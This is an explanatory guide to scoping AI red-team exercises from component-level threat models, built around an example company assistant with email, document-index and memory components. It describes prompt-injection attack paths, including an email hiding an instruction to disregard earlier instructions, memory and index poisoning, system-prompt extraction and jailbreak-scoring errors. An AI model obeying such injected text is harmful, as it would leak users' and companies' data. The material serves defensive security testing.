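# Scoping AI red-team exercises from component-level threat models

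## What does it mean to scope an AI red-team exercise from a threat model?

A red-team exercise is an authorised, time-limited attempt to attack a system as a real adversary would, to find its weaknesses before one does. Nobody has time to try everything, so someone has to decide beforehand what the testers will attack, which attacker they will imitate and what harm they will look for. The scope is the written record of that decision. One way to set it is to first draw up a threat model, which is a structured account of the system's components, who might attack them, how, and what harm could result. The testers then choose their tests from the threat model instead of trying whatever occurs to them.

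Teams that attack ordinary computer systems commonly scope their exercises from a threat model, but teams that test AI systems often do not, partly because of how they came to use the word "red-teaming".

### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The term later broadened. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and panels of independent advisers as red teams, alongside teams that played the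 enemy or attacked computer systems. The board thought that few organisations did red-teaming well, and members of its task force said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams themselves.

The practice spread to computer security in the 1960s, when people began to share machines and one user's data sat in the same memory as another's. RAND carried out "penetration studies" of these early systems for the government, trying to get around their security controls. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a panel working for the US Air Force reported in October 1972 that such "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to defeat the controls of an existing system. In the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems.

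Red teaming was extended to AI gradually. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-team exercises for AI technologies and listed as an open question how knowledge of the skills an attacker needs should inform the threat model. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team at first looked mainly for conventional security vulnerabilities and for inputs that machine-learning classifiers would misclassify.

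After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a much larger public learned the term "red-teaming" in a narrower sense. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. They tried to get the models to misbehave, for instance to state a wrong answer to a maths problem confidently or to reveal a fake credit card number. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published that October by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jessica Ji described the event and pointed out that this kind of red-teaming need not involve hacking, and that some experts considered it closer to stress testing. It also leaves out AI systems that do not take instructions in ordinary language.

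The newer sense of red-teaming has become established. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, define red-teaming as interacting with a system to try to make it produce undesired outcomes. Five practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that work on generative AI emphasizes finding harmful content before release, which is less prominent in tests of other systems. The older sense is also still in use, and Microsoft's team works in both, testing for security failures, such as data theft, and safety failures, such as a model writing hate speech.

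AI and cyber red teaming have grown far apart, as their publications show. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a red team and its host agree on the scope. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect record of what teams did, so these counts may exaggerate the difference in practice. Sinha and colleagues want the two traditions to merge, but they acknowledge the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that borrowed structure would hold back a fast-changing field.

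Participants in a workshop that CSET describes in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial testing but has no established best practices. In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster for DEF CON 34, Ji and Shea-Blymyer list inconsistent testing among the field's problems. They consider it especially pressing now that red teams have begun to evaluate agents, which are systems that act through tools as well as produce text.

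### What a threat model contains

A separate CSET guide on choosing red-teaming software explains the idea with the example of a bank, which has to decide which threat it wants to test before it can equip its red team. A bank that fears burglars would give the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it would provide personnel files instead, because lockpicks would only give the tester away.

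CSET divides the threat model for an AI system into six fields and fills them in for two cases from real exercises on language models.

| Field | Enterprise assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | A language model built into a company's core functions | A language model with a chat window and some knowledge of law |
| Privileges | Reads, writes and sends email; has access to private company data | Converses with users |
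| Human actors | Attackers who know something about the system and want private data out of it | Ordinary users, who may know little about law or about the risks of AI |
| Vulnerability | The model follows hidden instructions to fetch company data and send it to the attackers | The model gives false legal information and advice |
| Downstream impact | Finances, customer data or plans become public, or someone uses them against the company | Users act on the advice, and may face fines or sanctions for using false information in court |
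| Defence | Ignore malicious prompts in email; flag attackers to human support staff | Decline to give legal advice; point to reputable sources |

The fields determine which tests are in scope and how to judge a result. A confident paragraph that gets tenancy law wrong is a failure for the chatbot, but it is irrelevant to a test of whether the enterprise assistant leaks data. Changing one or two fields can also produce a different exercise. In CSET's example, a tool uses malicious prompts to make an enterprise assistant email out confidential information. The results would reveal little about the risk that the same assistant, working for a well-meaning user, destroys some of the company's digital infrastructure on its own.

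The chatbot case has no attacker, only people who trust a bad answer. Microsoft's team imitates harmless users as well as hostile ones, so "threat" in this literature can include harm that nobody intends. Bullwinkel and colleagues use much the same fields as CSET under other names: system, actor, weakness and impact. They also add the attacker's tactics and techniques, which they label where they can from public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS.

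The vulnerability in the first case is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker can type the text into a chat window or, in an indirect injection, place it in material that the model reads during its task. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction to disregard earlier instructions and show a malicious link. The user, who has done nothing unusual, then sees the link in the summary. The attack is possible because language models often struggle to distinguish the system developer's instructions from the data they are supposed to process.

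### Components, boundaries and limits

CSET's table lists privileges for the enterprise assistant as a whole. A component-level threat model divides the assistant into components, which are parts of an AI system that an attacker can attack, or that can fail, separately from the rest.

Suppose a company has built an assistant for its staff, with seven components. Employees type requests into a chat interface. Orchestration code, which is ordinary software, passes each request to a language model together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. The model belongs to an outside vendor, and the company can access it only through the vendor's API. A document index lets the assistant search the company's files and add relevant passages to the model's input. An email tool reads incoming mail and can send replies. A long-term memory keeps facts from one conversation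 for use in later ones, and a log store records what the assistant was asked and what it did.

Trust boundaries lie between these parts, at the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that its owner trusts to different degrees. An email from a stranger crosses one when the assistant reads it. The model's output crosses another when the orchestration code treats a line of it as a command to send mail. Every request also crosses one when it leaves the company for the vendor's servers, and the response crosses it again on the way back. A sentence can cross several boundaries in turn, passing from an email to the model, then into long-term memory, and a week later into a different conversation.

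The scope is a written statement of which components, attackers, routes and harms an exercise will and will not cover. For this assistant, it might include an outsider who can only send email and exclude attacks on the vendor's own servers, because the company has no right to authorise them.

Rules of engagement are the agreed terms for what testers may do, to which systems, when, and how they must stop. In the cyber practice that Sinha and colleagues describe, the term covers a larger agreement that includes the scope and threat model. Such an agreement also settles when testers may publish their findings and what legal protection they have if they act in good faith. AI systems with tools need extra clauses because their actions during a test can have real effects, such as when a tester gets the example assistant to send an email. Sarath Nair, a consultant writing for the security company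 LevelBlue in *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, lists limits on the number of queries, procedures for undoing changes, people to call when something goes wrong, and agreed limits on what an agent may do during the test.

### Where an exercise can start

Testers can start by looking for any failure at all, by choosing something an attacker wants, or by working from a diagram of the system. Which approach finds more of the important failures is an empirical question, but they also differ in what they require and in what the host organisation receives at the end.

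Open-ended probing means looking for whatever failures the testers can find, without a prior list of threats. The DEF CON competition came close to this, although the organisers did set challenges. The work needs inventive testers of many different kinds. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, calls for diverse backgrounds and expertise in the subjects where harm could occur. Testers need to know very little about how the system works, since a chat window is enough to begin. The organisers still need detailed instructions, rules of engagement and a standard for what counts as a violation. The exercise produces a collection of inputs and the bad outputs they led to, possibly including failures that nobody had thought to list. With the example assistant, the testers would probably spend most of their time in the chat interface, and they would try the long-term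 memory only if it occurred to them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Testers can narrow down what to test by considering what the system can do and where people use it. For example, a small model that cannot read base64, a common way of encoding data, will not obey instructions hidden in it, so testing that attack would waste effort. The same model also poses a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. The resulting attacks often involve several components. In one Microsoft operation, the testers discovered which internal functions an application had, induced it to write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

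This kind of exercise demands a lot from the client. In LevelBlue's version, the testers choose attacker profiles based on intelligence about the client's industry, and the client must identify the data it most wants to protect. The client's security operations staff and incident responders may also take part, because one aim is to see whether they notice the attack. The client receives an account of how the attack unfolded, which controls failed, and what the defenders detected or missed. For the example assistant, the testers might start with the outcome "a competitor obtains our customer list" and look for a way to achieve it through email, the document index or any other route.

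Starting from the architecture reverses the order. The testers ask for diagrams, data flows, component lists, the system prompt and the tool definitions, and meet with the engineers who built the system. They then look for ways each component and trust boundary could fail. This takes a lot of the engineers' time during planning and less once testing begins. Each finding is tied to a particular component and the controls missing from it, so engineers know where to make the repair. In the example assistant, the testers would examine the log store even if no one had thought of an attacker who wanted the logs.

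LevelBlue calls this architecture-led service a penetration test and reserves "red team" for the attacker-led one. It advises many clients to start with the penetration test and move to the red team after fixing basic weaknesses. LevelBlue sells both services, so it benefits from this advice. The two are less distinct than their names suggest, because a component-level threat model starts with the architecture but must also consider attackers. An entry for the email tool, for example, is incomplete until it names someone who could send the email and what that person would gain.

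## How is an AI system divided into components, and how are threats found for each?

A chapter of *Practical AI Security* (No Starch Press) gives the usual steps for building a component-level threat model: defining the system's boundaries, identifying its assets, mapping how data moves through it, and listing possible threats and vulnerabilities. Teams can change the order. Drawing the data flows early helps because the drawing shows where the assets are and who can reach them.

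### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram shows the people and outside systems that exchange data with the system, the programs that process the data, the stores that hold it, and an arrow for each movement of data between them. In the example assistant, the orchestration code combines an employee's question with the system prompt, passages from the document index and entries from the long-term memory, and sends it all to the vendor's API. The API returns either an answer for the employee or a request to use the email tool. The code then saves any new facts to the memory and copies the exchange to the log store.

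All this takes seconds, but other flows take days, and engineers easily leave them off the drawing. Suppose an indexing program adds new documents from the company's shared folders to the index every night. Developers also install updated software packages, mostly written by people they have never met, and support staff read the logs when an employee complains about an answer.

The drawing should also show whose permissions each program uses. The indexing program runs under a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, which can read every shared folder. The email tool sends messages from the mailbox of the employee using the assistant. Both rely on delegated permissions, meaning that the assistant acts with authority granted by someone else.

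The team then marks the trust boundaries on the arrows. The arrow that brings in strangers' email obviously needs one. The arrow from the shared folders to the index also needs one, because any contractor can save a file in a shared folder and the index may then pass its contents to the whole company.

The model is harder to draw because the boundaries between its inputs disappear inside it. The system prompt, the question, the retrieved passages and a stranger's email reach the model as a single stretch of text, so a cautious team trusts the model's output only as much as the least trustworthy text in its input. For example, once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the team would trust its next request to send a message no more than it trusts the email.

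Dehghantanha (2026) mapped the trust boundaries of agent systems from more than 20 studies, industry reports and standards, and grouped the attacks into prompt injection, poisoning of the knowledge base, exploits of tools and plug-ins, and threats that emerge among multiple agents. The example assistant has only one agent, so its team can skip the last group. The other three groups correspond to boundaries the team has already drawn, at the email tool and the document index.

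### What is worth protecting

An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or corruption would hurt the company. For the assistant, the obvious assets are the company's documents and the employees' conversations. The accuracy of the assistant's answers is also an asset, because people act on them, and so is its power to send email in an employee's name. The system prompt is worth less than people often assume, unless someone has put a password or a confidential rule in it. The vendor's model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, are extremely valuable to the vendor rather than to the company.

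*Practical AI Security* considers assets early in the process, and *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) bases its whole method on them. The method works up from the assets to the conventional and AI-specific weaknesses that could affect them, instead of analysing individual attacks within one product. This lets a security team quantify its assumptions about a third-party component without seeing how the component works. The company in the example cannot inspect the vendor's servers, but it can write down that the confidentiality of every request depends on them.

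The list of assets also reduces the work. With seven components and six types of threat for each, the team has 42 combinations to consider before it identifies any attackers. It can quickly drop any combination that would not harm an asset.

### Asking what could go wrong

For each component, the team asks who can write to it, read from it or make it act, whether directly or indirectly. For example, the access settings allow only the orchestration code to write to the long-term memory. But that code saves facts from conversations, and a conversation may include a summary of an email from a stranger. The stranger can therefore write to the memory without an account.

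To work out what these people could do, teams often use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999 for ordinary software. Each letter stands for a type of threat:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone or something else.
- **Tampering** is changing data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when no record can prove otherwise.
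- **Information disclosure** is exposing data to someone who should not see it.
- **Denial of service** is making the system unavailable or too slow to use.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining powers that the attacker should not have.

Applied to four of the assistant's components, the checklist gives results like these:

| | Model | Document index | Long-term memory | Email tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
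| Spoofing | Text in an email poses as an instruction from the developer | A forged document poses as official policy | An entry from an email poses as something the employee said | A recipient takes the assistant's message for the employee's own |
| Tampering | Someone alters the weights or the system prompt | Someone plants or edits a document | Someone gets a false fact saved | Someone alters the tool's code or description |
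| Repudiation | No record shows which text led to an output | No record shows who added a passage | No record shows where an entry came from | The log cannot show whether the employee or an email caused a message |
| Information disclosure | The model reveals the system prompt | A search returns passages the employee may not read | One employee's facts appear in another's conversation | The tool sends documents outside the company |
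| Denial of service | Very long requests use up the budget | Junk documents crowd out useful ones | Junk entries crowd out useful ones | A flood of messages gets the company's mail blocked |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's text gains the force of an instruction | An employee benefits from the service account's wider access | Text from a stranger returns later as trusted background | A stranger gets the use of an employee's mailbox |

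The usual method has to change for the index and the memory, because text from either one enters the model's input, where the model may follow it as an instruction. In ordinary software, teams commonly consider elevation of privilege for programs but not for data stores, since a file on a disk does nothing by itself. A team that kept to the usual chart would leave elevation of privilege blank for both the index and the memory, and miss one of the main reasons to attack them.

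Tools create a different problem because an attacker can misuse the assistant's permissions without breaking into an account. For example, a stranger's email might cause the assistant to send out a document. Every permission check passes because the assistant is working for an employee who is allowed to read the document and send email. Computer scientists call a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority a "confused deputy". A tester looking for this failure has to check whose instructions caused the action, since the permissions will look correct.

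STRIDE also has no category for wrong answers that nobody caused on purpose. A team that wants to cover harm without an attacker, such as an employee relying on an invented contract clause, has to add it from another list.

### How published frameworks divide an AI system

Several organisations have published ways to divide AI systems into components, which a team can compare with its drawing. Most were written for different purposes, and they vary in where they place an agent's parts.

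Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, wrote for people who assess the security of US government systems. Their employer, MITRE, is the non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue. They divide a system into four elements:

- The *environment* is the operational setting, including the network, computing power and storage.
- The *AI platform* is the application software, the AI software and the operating system.
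- The *AI model* is the program that turns input into predictions, recommendations or content.
- *AI data* is the data used for training and tuning models.

Kressel and colleagues treat the environment, platform, model and data as a complete set of elements, so every risk must belong to at least one. They then list threats and, for each element, choose relevant security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue. For "model exposure", which includes model theft, they list nine controls for the environment, nine for the platform, twelve for the model and six for the data. "Least privilege", the rule that an account should have only the access it needs, appears under all four. They also supply interview questions for each element, which a red team could reuse when interviewing the engineers.

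This division shows that one threat can require defences in several places. When a company uses an outside AI service, Kressel and colleagues also want it to determine exactly which parts of each control are its own responsibility and which it can leave to the provider.

The document index and the memory are harder to classify. Neither holds data for training or tuning, so neither meets the definition of AI data, and a team would probably have to list them as storage, under the environment. However, the threat entries cover more data than the definition does. The data poisoning entry also includes data stored for testing "or other operations", and another entry covers unvetted changes to operational data.

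Testers also need to ask whether any part of the system has changed, because an assistant with long-term memory can repeat last week's secret even if its weights are the same. This undermines an argument in *SAFE-AI* that is sound for a model on its own. Kressel and colleagues reason that exposing a locally run model to sensitive information cannot directly cause a leak if the model does not change, and that its owner must treat it as sensitive if it does.

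The *AI Testing Guide* (November 2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, contains 32 tests: 14 for the application layer, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. Many correspond directly to entries in a threat model, such as indirect prompt injection, prompt disclosure and supply-chain tampering. Others cover harms that STRIDE misses because they need no attacker, including hallucinations, biased content and people's over-reliance on AI.

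Before the tests comes a chapter on threat modelling, which places OWASP's threats on an architecture and draws on the component map of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). Google's *SAIF risk map components* lists twelve components in four areas:

- *Data* covers data sources, filtering and processing, and training data.
- *Infrastructure* covers model frameworks and code; training, tuning and evaluation; data and model storage; and model serving.
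- *Model* covers the model itself, input handling and output handling.
- *Application* covers the application and the agent.

The map covers model development in detail. This would help a company that trains its own model remember, for example, that someone could tamper with the data between collection and training. But the example company rents its model through an API, so the vendor is responsible for most of what the map covers. The index, the memory and the email tool all have to fit into the application area, which has only two entries. Google also uses "agent" in two ways. An application that can use tools is "sometimes referred to as an Agent", but the agent component is a service or another model that the application calls. The email tool would be an agent in this second sense, though few people would call it one.

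Google's separate account of agents is more useful here because it treats tools, retrieved content and auxiliary models as components with their own risks. Tools need narrow permissions. A deceptive description of a third-party tool can also trick an agent into harmful actions. The main risk with retrieved content is that an attacker corrupts it to manipulate the output.

OWASP divides the tool problem between two layers, with "agentic behavior limits" as an application test and "plugin boundary violations" and "capability misuse" as infrastructure tests. If the assistant emails a contract to a stranger, the failure could fall under any of these tests, or under indirect prompt injection. If a company gives the application tests to one team and the infrastructure tests to another, each team could expect the other to test the email tool. None of the 32 tests has memory in its title. In another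 document, on the core security risks of agents, OWASP has separate entries for tool misuse, access control violations, and memory and context manipulation.

RAND organises its guidance around the places where systems fail. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI security in general and includes a section on high-risk systems. RAND's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems* defines such systems by what the model can do and how people use it. It combines a baseline of controls with adjustments for different architectures, because two systems with similar abilities can face different attacks. If the example company moved from the vendor's API to a model on its own servers, employees might notice no difference, but the company would have to protect the servers and the model files itself.

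RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* names six places where high-risk systems often fail:

- data inputs and retrieval paths
- tools and code execution
- orchestration and "glue code", the ordinary software that connects the parts
- model access and identity
- deployment and hosting
- output handling

Memory that stores harmful or sensitive information comes under orchestration, and excessively broad service permissions come under access and identity. RAND also states that most real-world failures originate in the glue code rather than the model. It gives no figures, so a team should not use this claim as a reason to skip testing the model, but it is a useful warning for teams that red-team only through a chat window.

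The differences are easiest to see by looking for the assistant's parts in each scheme:

| Part of the assistant | SAFE-AI | OWASP testing guide | SAIF map | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI model | Model | The model | No heading of its own; covered through access and hosting |
| Document index | Storage in the environment | Application, through a test of embedding manipulation | No entry | Data inputs and retrieval paths |
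| Long-term memory | Storage in the environment | No test named for it | No entry | Orchestration |
| Email tool | AI platform | Split between application and infrastructure | Agent | Tools and code execution |
| Delegated permissions | No element; access controls in all four | Split between application and infrastructure | No entry | Model access and identity |
| Log store | Storage in the environment | No test named for it | No entry | Only as missing audit trails |

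Some of these placements are judgements, since the frameworks do not discuss this assistant. RAND's scheme comes closest to the assistant's architecture, but it treats logs only as a defence that may be missing, not as something an attacker may want to read. Delegated permissions are difficult to place in every scheme because they are a relation between a person, a program and a resource rather than a component, so they belong on the arrows of the drawing.

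In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other government agencies also advise organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. The example company ignored this advice by letting its index read every shared folder.

A team could also divide the system much more finely. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) divide generative AI into parts ranging from the training data and tokenization, which splits text into the units a model processes, through the model's internal layers to the interfaces for using it. They identify 31 classes of vulnerability, most of which they consider fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. A developer could use this level of detail to plan tests of its own model.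 The example company can only send requests to the vendor's model and read the replies, so treating the model's internal layers as components would add threats that the company could not test separately.

The company can reasonably keep its seven components and use the published schemes to check for omissions. A component should be listed separately if different people can access it or would have to repair it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly distinguishes companies that deploy agents from those that provide the tools and harnesses (the software around a model that lets it act). The company can restrict the email tool's permissions immediately, but it can only ask the vendor to make the model more resistant to prompt injection.

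### Describing the attacker

A test plan needs a more specific description of the attacker than "a hacker". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an attacker by goal, capability, knowledge and the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs. It treats predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, separately from generative AI, but the same approach works for both.

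An attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), or to obtain restricted information (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions on what a model will help with. They use "privacy" more broadly than in everyday speech, to include stealing details of the model itself. One method can serve several goals. They list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, so testers whose scope names only the method would not know what counts as success.

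**Capability.** This is what the attacker can control or do. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- control of some training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the data that the finished model receives
- control of the labels on the training data, which some attackers lack
- control of the source code, including third-party libraries
- query access, meaning the ability to send requests and see the results

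An employee of the example company has query access. A stranger with an email address lacks that access but can control part of what the model reads, which is enough for an indirect injection.

**Knowledge.** In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interfaces as any other user. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case.

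What the company tells its testers affects what a result means. If it gives them the system prompt and the tool definitions, they will probably find more weaknesses in a week, but a successful attack would show only that a well-informed attacker, such as a former employee, could do it. The team would need another test to find out whether a stranger could.

Attackers can act during a model's training or after it goes into use. "Poisoning" usually means inserting or changing some of a model's training data. People also use the word for planting a document in an index, which happens after training and leaves the model unchanged. The distinction matters to testers because a company can quickly delete a planted document but may have to replace a model that has learned from bad data.

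NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, excludes failures that happen without an attacker and leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. A team that used only its index would find the prompt injection but could miss an unsecured log store. The 2025 edition also covers agents only briefly, with less than a page on their security. Its index of attacks on generative AI lists "compromising connected resources" only as a privacy compromise, although an agent with tools could also delete or alter files.

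On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, that focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The draft refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), so a search for the older term may miss it. It still describes attackers by goal, capability, knowledge and life-cycle stage, so a company can keep its existing attacker descriptions and check them against the new index. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026 and may change the entries afterwards. A team that cites an entry in a threat model should record that it came from the draft.

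### Eight threats to the example assistant

The team can now go through its drawing, with the assets and attackers beside it, and write down the threats that are specific enough to discuss. It ends up with eight:

| Threat | Where it starts | Who could do it | Goal in NIST's terms | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1. An incoming email makes the assistant send out company documents | Email tool | A stranger who can email an employee | Privacy | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege |
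| T2. A planted document changes the assistant's answers | Document index | Anyone who can save a file in a shared folder | Integrity | Tampering |
| T3. A false memory persists into later sessions | Long-term memory | Anyone whose text reaches a conversation | Integrity | Tampering |
| T4. A user reads documents beyond their permission | Document index | An employee with an ordinary account | Privacy | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege |
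| T5. The assistant discloses its system prompt | Model | An employee with an ordinary account | Privacy | Information disclosure |
| T6. Someone tampers with a software dependency | Orchestration code | Someone who can alter a package the company installs | Depends on what the altered code does | Tampering |
| T7. The log store leaks conversations | Log store | Curious support staff, or an intruder with a stolen password | Outside the taxonomy, as a conventional attack | Information disclosure |
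| T8. Someone steals the vendor's model weights | Model | An intruder or dishonest employee at the vendor | Privacy | Information disclosure |

Following the arrows from the email tool through the model and back reveals T1. A stranger's message contains an instruction, the model follows it, the assistant finds a document in the index, and the email tool sends that document from the employee's mailbox. The table lists T1 under the component where it starts, but the threat involves four components. Failures that arise between components are easy to miss when a team examines components one at a time.

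In T2, the attacker wants employees to believe something false, such as that a supplier has a new bank account number. A contractor with access to one shared folder could do this if the index treats a contractor's file like one from the finance department. The assistant might then give the wrong number even while working as its engineers intended.

T3 could begin with the same sentence in the same email as T1, but the harm comes later. Suppose the assistant saves a false memory entry saying that an employee wants an outside address copied on all contract discussions. The email may be gone by the time the assistant uses this entry, and a tester who starts a fresh conversation for every attempt without checking the memory would see nothing wrong. The team should record how long entries last and whether employees can see and delete them.

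T4 can happen without anyone tricking the system. The indexing program can read every folder, so the index includes salary reviews and legal advice. Unless the orchestration code checks each employee's permissions before adding a passage to the model's input, an innocent question about pay could bring up a colleague's salary. A rule in the system prompt against revealing such information is a weak substitute for this check, because the model has already received the text.

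The harm from T5 depends on what is in the prompt. If it contains only instructions about tone and format, disclosure is a minor embarrassment. If a developer has put another system's password in it, an employee who obtains the prompt can also enter that system. The team has to read the prompt before it can describe this threat properly.

T6 and T7 are ordinary software problems, and a team that thinks of red-teaming as conversation with a model may overlook them. An altered package would run with all the permissions of the orchestration code, including access to the index and the mailboxes. The log store contains the same confidential passages as the conversations it records, but it often keeps them much longer and is monitored by fewer people. Some of the people who can read it are authorized to do so, and Kressel and colleagues repeatedly warn that access controls do not remove the risk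 from insiders.

The list omits denial of service. If the assistant stopped working for a day, employees would go back to searching the folders themselves, which the company has decided is acceptable. A hospital might decide differently about an assistant that finds patients' allergies. Repudiation has no entry of its own either, but the team adds a note to T1 that investigators need a log showing what text caused each message.

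T8, the theft of the model's weights, stays on the list even though the company cannot attack the vendor's servers to test it. The theft would mostly hurt the vendor, but a thief could also study the model in private and prepare attacks that work on the company's assistant. A threat model lists what could happen, including threats the company can neither test nor prevent. The company decides separately how much each threat matters and what to do about it.

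## How does a list of threats become the scope of an exercise?

The eight threats to the example assistant are still too vague to test. For example, "An incoming email makes the assistant send out company documents" does not specify what the attacker can do, which documents matter, or how a tester would know that one had left the company. The team has to specify these details for each threat, choose which threats are worth testing, and agree in advance when the testers may stop.

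Published methods often put scoping before threat modeling. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* starts with objectives and scope and identifies threats later. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists a newer eight-phase manual that was open for public comment in July 2026. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, teams set the scope in the first phase and map trust boundaries and data flows in the third. Taken literally, this order would fix the scope before teams had a threat model to base it on.

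The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) avoids this by scoping twice. Planners first set a general policy, such as where to test and how much to tell the testers. They can then refine or change it for each attack they plan. The example company does the same. It has decided that the exercise will cover the assistant and take 30 tester-days (one person's work for one day each), and it uses the list of threats to decide the rest.

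### Turning a threat into a claim

A scope item is one threat, written as a claim that a test can confirm or fail to confirm. It names the attacker, the attacker's starting access, the component where the attack enters, the harm, and the observation that would count as success. The item for T1 might read:

> A stranger with no account and only the ability to send email can send an employee a message that makes the assistant send a document from the index to an outside address when the employee asks for a summary of new mail. The test succeeds if a dummy contract that the testers put in the index arrives in a mailbox they control outside the company.

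The wording rules out several easier tests. The tester can't log in as an employee, since that would imitate a different attacker. The employee in the test may do nothing except ask for a summary, because an attack that needs the employee to paste in a strange command is much less worrying.

The last sentence of the item needs the most care. The assistant might reply that it has sent the contract when it has not, or it might send the contract without reporting it. A tester who reads only the chat window would get both cases wrong.

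*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test program that made a similar mistake. The program reported many successful jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. When the researchers read the replies, they found that most were refusals, which the scoring software had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase. They estimate that the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most such programs flag about 90% of real successes, but also about 30% of harmless replies from modern models.

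At those rates, most alarms are false when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 attempts in 1,000 succeed. The scorer flags nine of them, along with 297 of the 990 harmless replies, so only 3% of the flagged results are real. In general, the share of flagged results that are real is πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ), where π is the share of attempts that succeed, η is the share of successes that the scorer flags, and φ is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Checking for a dummy contract in an outside mailbox produces almost no false alarms, because the contract has no reason to be there unless the attack succeeded.

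The company chooses an equally concrete observation for each of the other threats it might test:

- **T2:** The assistant gives a test employee the false account number from a planted document, although the index also contains the correct one.
- **T3:** The assistant acts on a false memory in a new conversation, after the testers have deleted the email that planted it.
- **T4:** A passage from a restricted folder appears in the model's input when an employee without permission asks a question.
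- **T6:** The company's build system installs a harmless package that the testers have altered.

For T4, the testers check the model's input rather than its output, so the model's randomness doesn't affect the result. If a colleague's salary reaches the input, the permission check has failed, whether or not the model mentions the salary in a given answer.

### Recording items and attack paths

The company can record its scope items in the five parts that Bullwinkel and colleagues use at Microsoft: system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. Here is how the form might look for two items before testing:

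| Part | T1 | T4 |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant with its email tool and document index | The assistant with its document index |
| Actor | A stranger who can email an employee | An employee with an ordinary account, who may mean no harm |
| Methods | Indirect prompt injection by email, then misuse of the email tool | Ordinary questions about pay and legal matters |
| Weakness | The model follows instructions in email, and the tool sends messages without asking the employee | The orchestration code does not check the employee's permissions before adding a passage |
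| Impact | Confidential documents leave the company | An employee reads a colleague's salary or the company's legal advice |

At this stage the methods and the weakness are guesses. After the test, the testers replace them with what they did and found, so the plan and the finding use the same record. The form has no separate place for the attacker's starting access or for the observation that counts as success, so the company adds a line for each.

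A single item can follow an attack path, a sequence of steps through several components that ends in a harm. For T1, the testers can watch four steps as well as the final result: the stranger's text reaches the model, the model queries the index for the contract, the index returns it, and the email tool sends it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides attacks on language-model systems in a similar way. Its testers first check whether malicious input can get past the input filters or into a source the model reads. They then check whether the model produces the harmful output, and finally whether that output gets past later checks and does damage. For an assistant that searches internal records, they would also check whether the database holds more confidential staff information than it needs.

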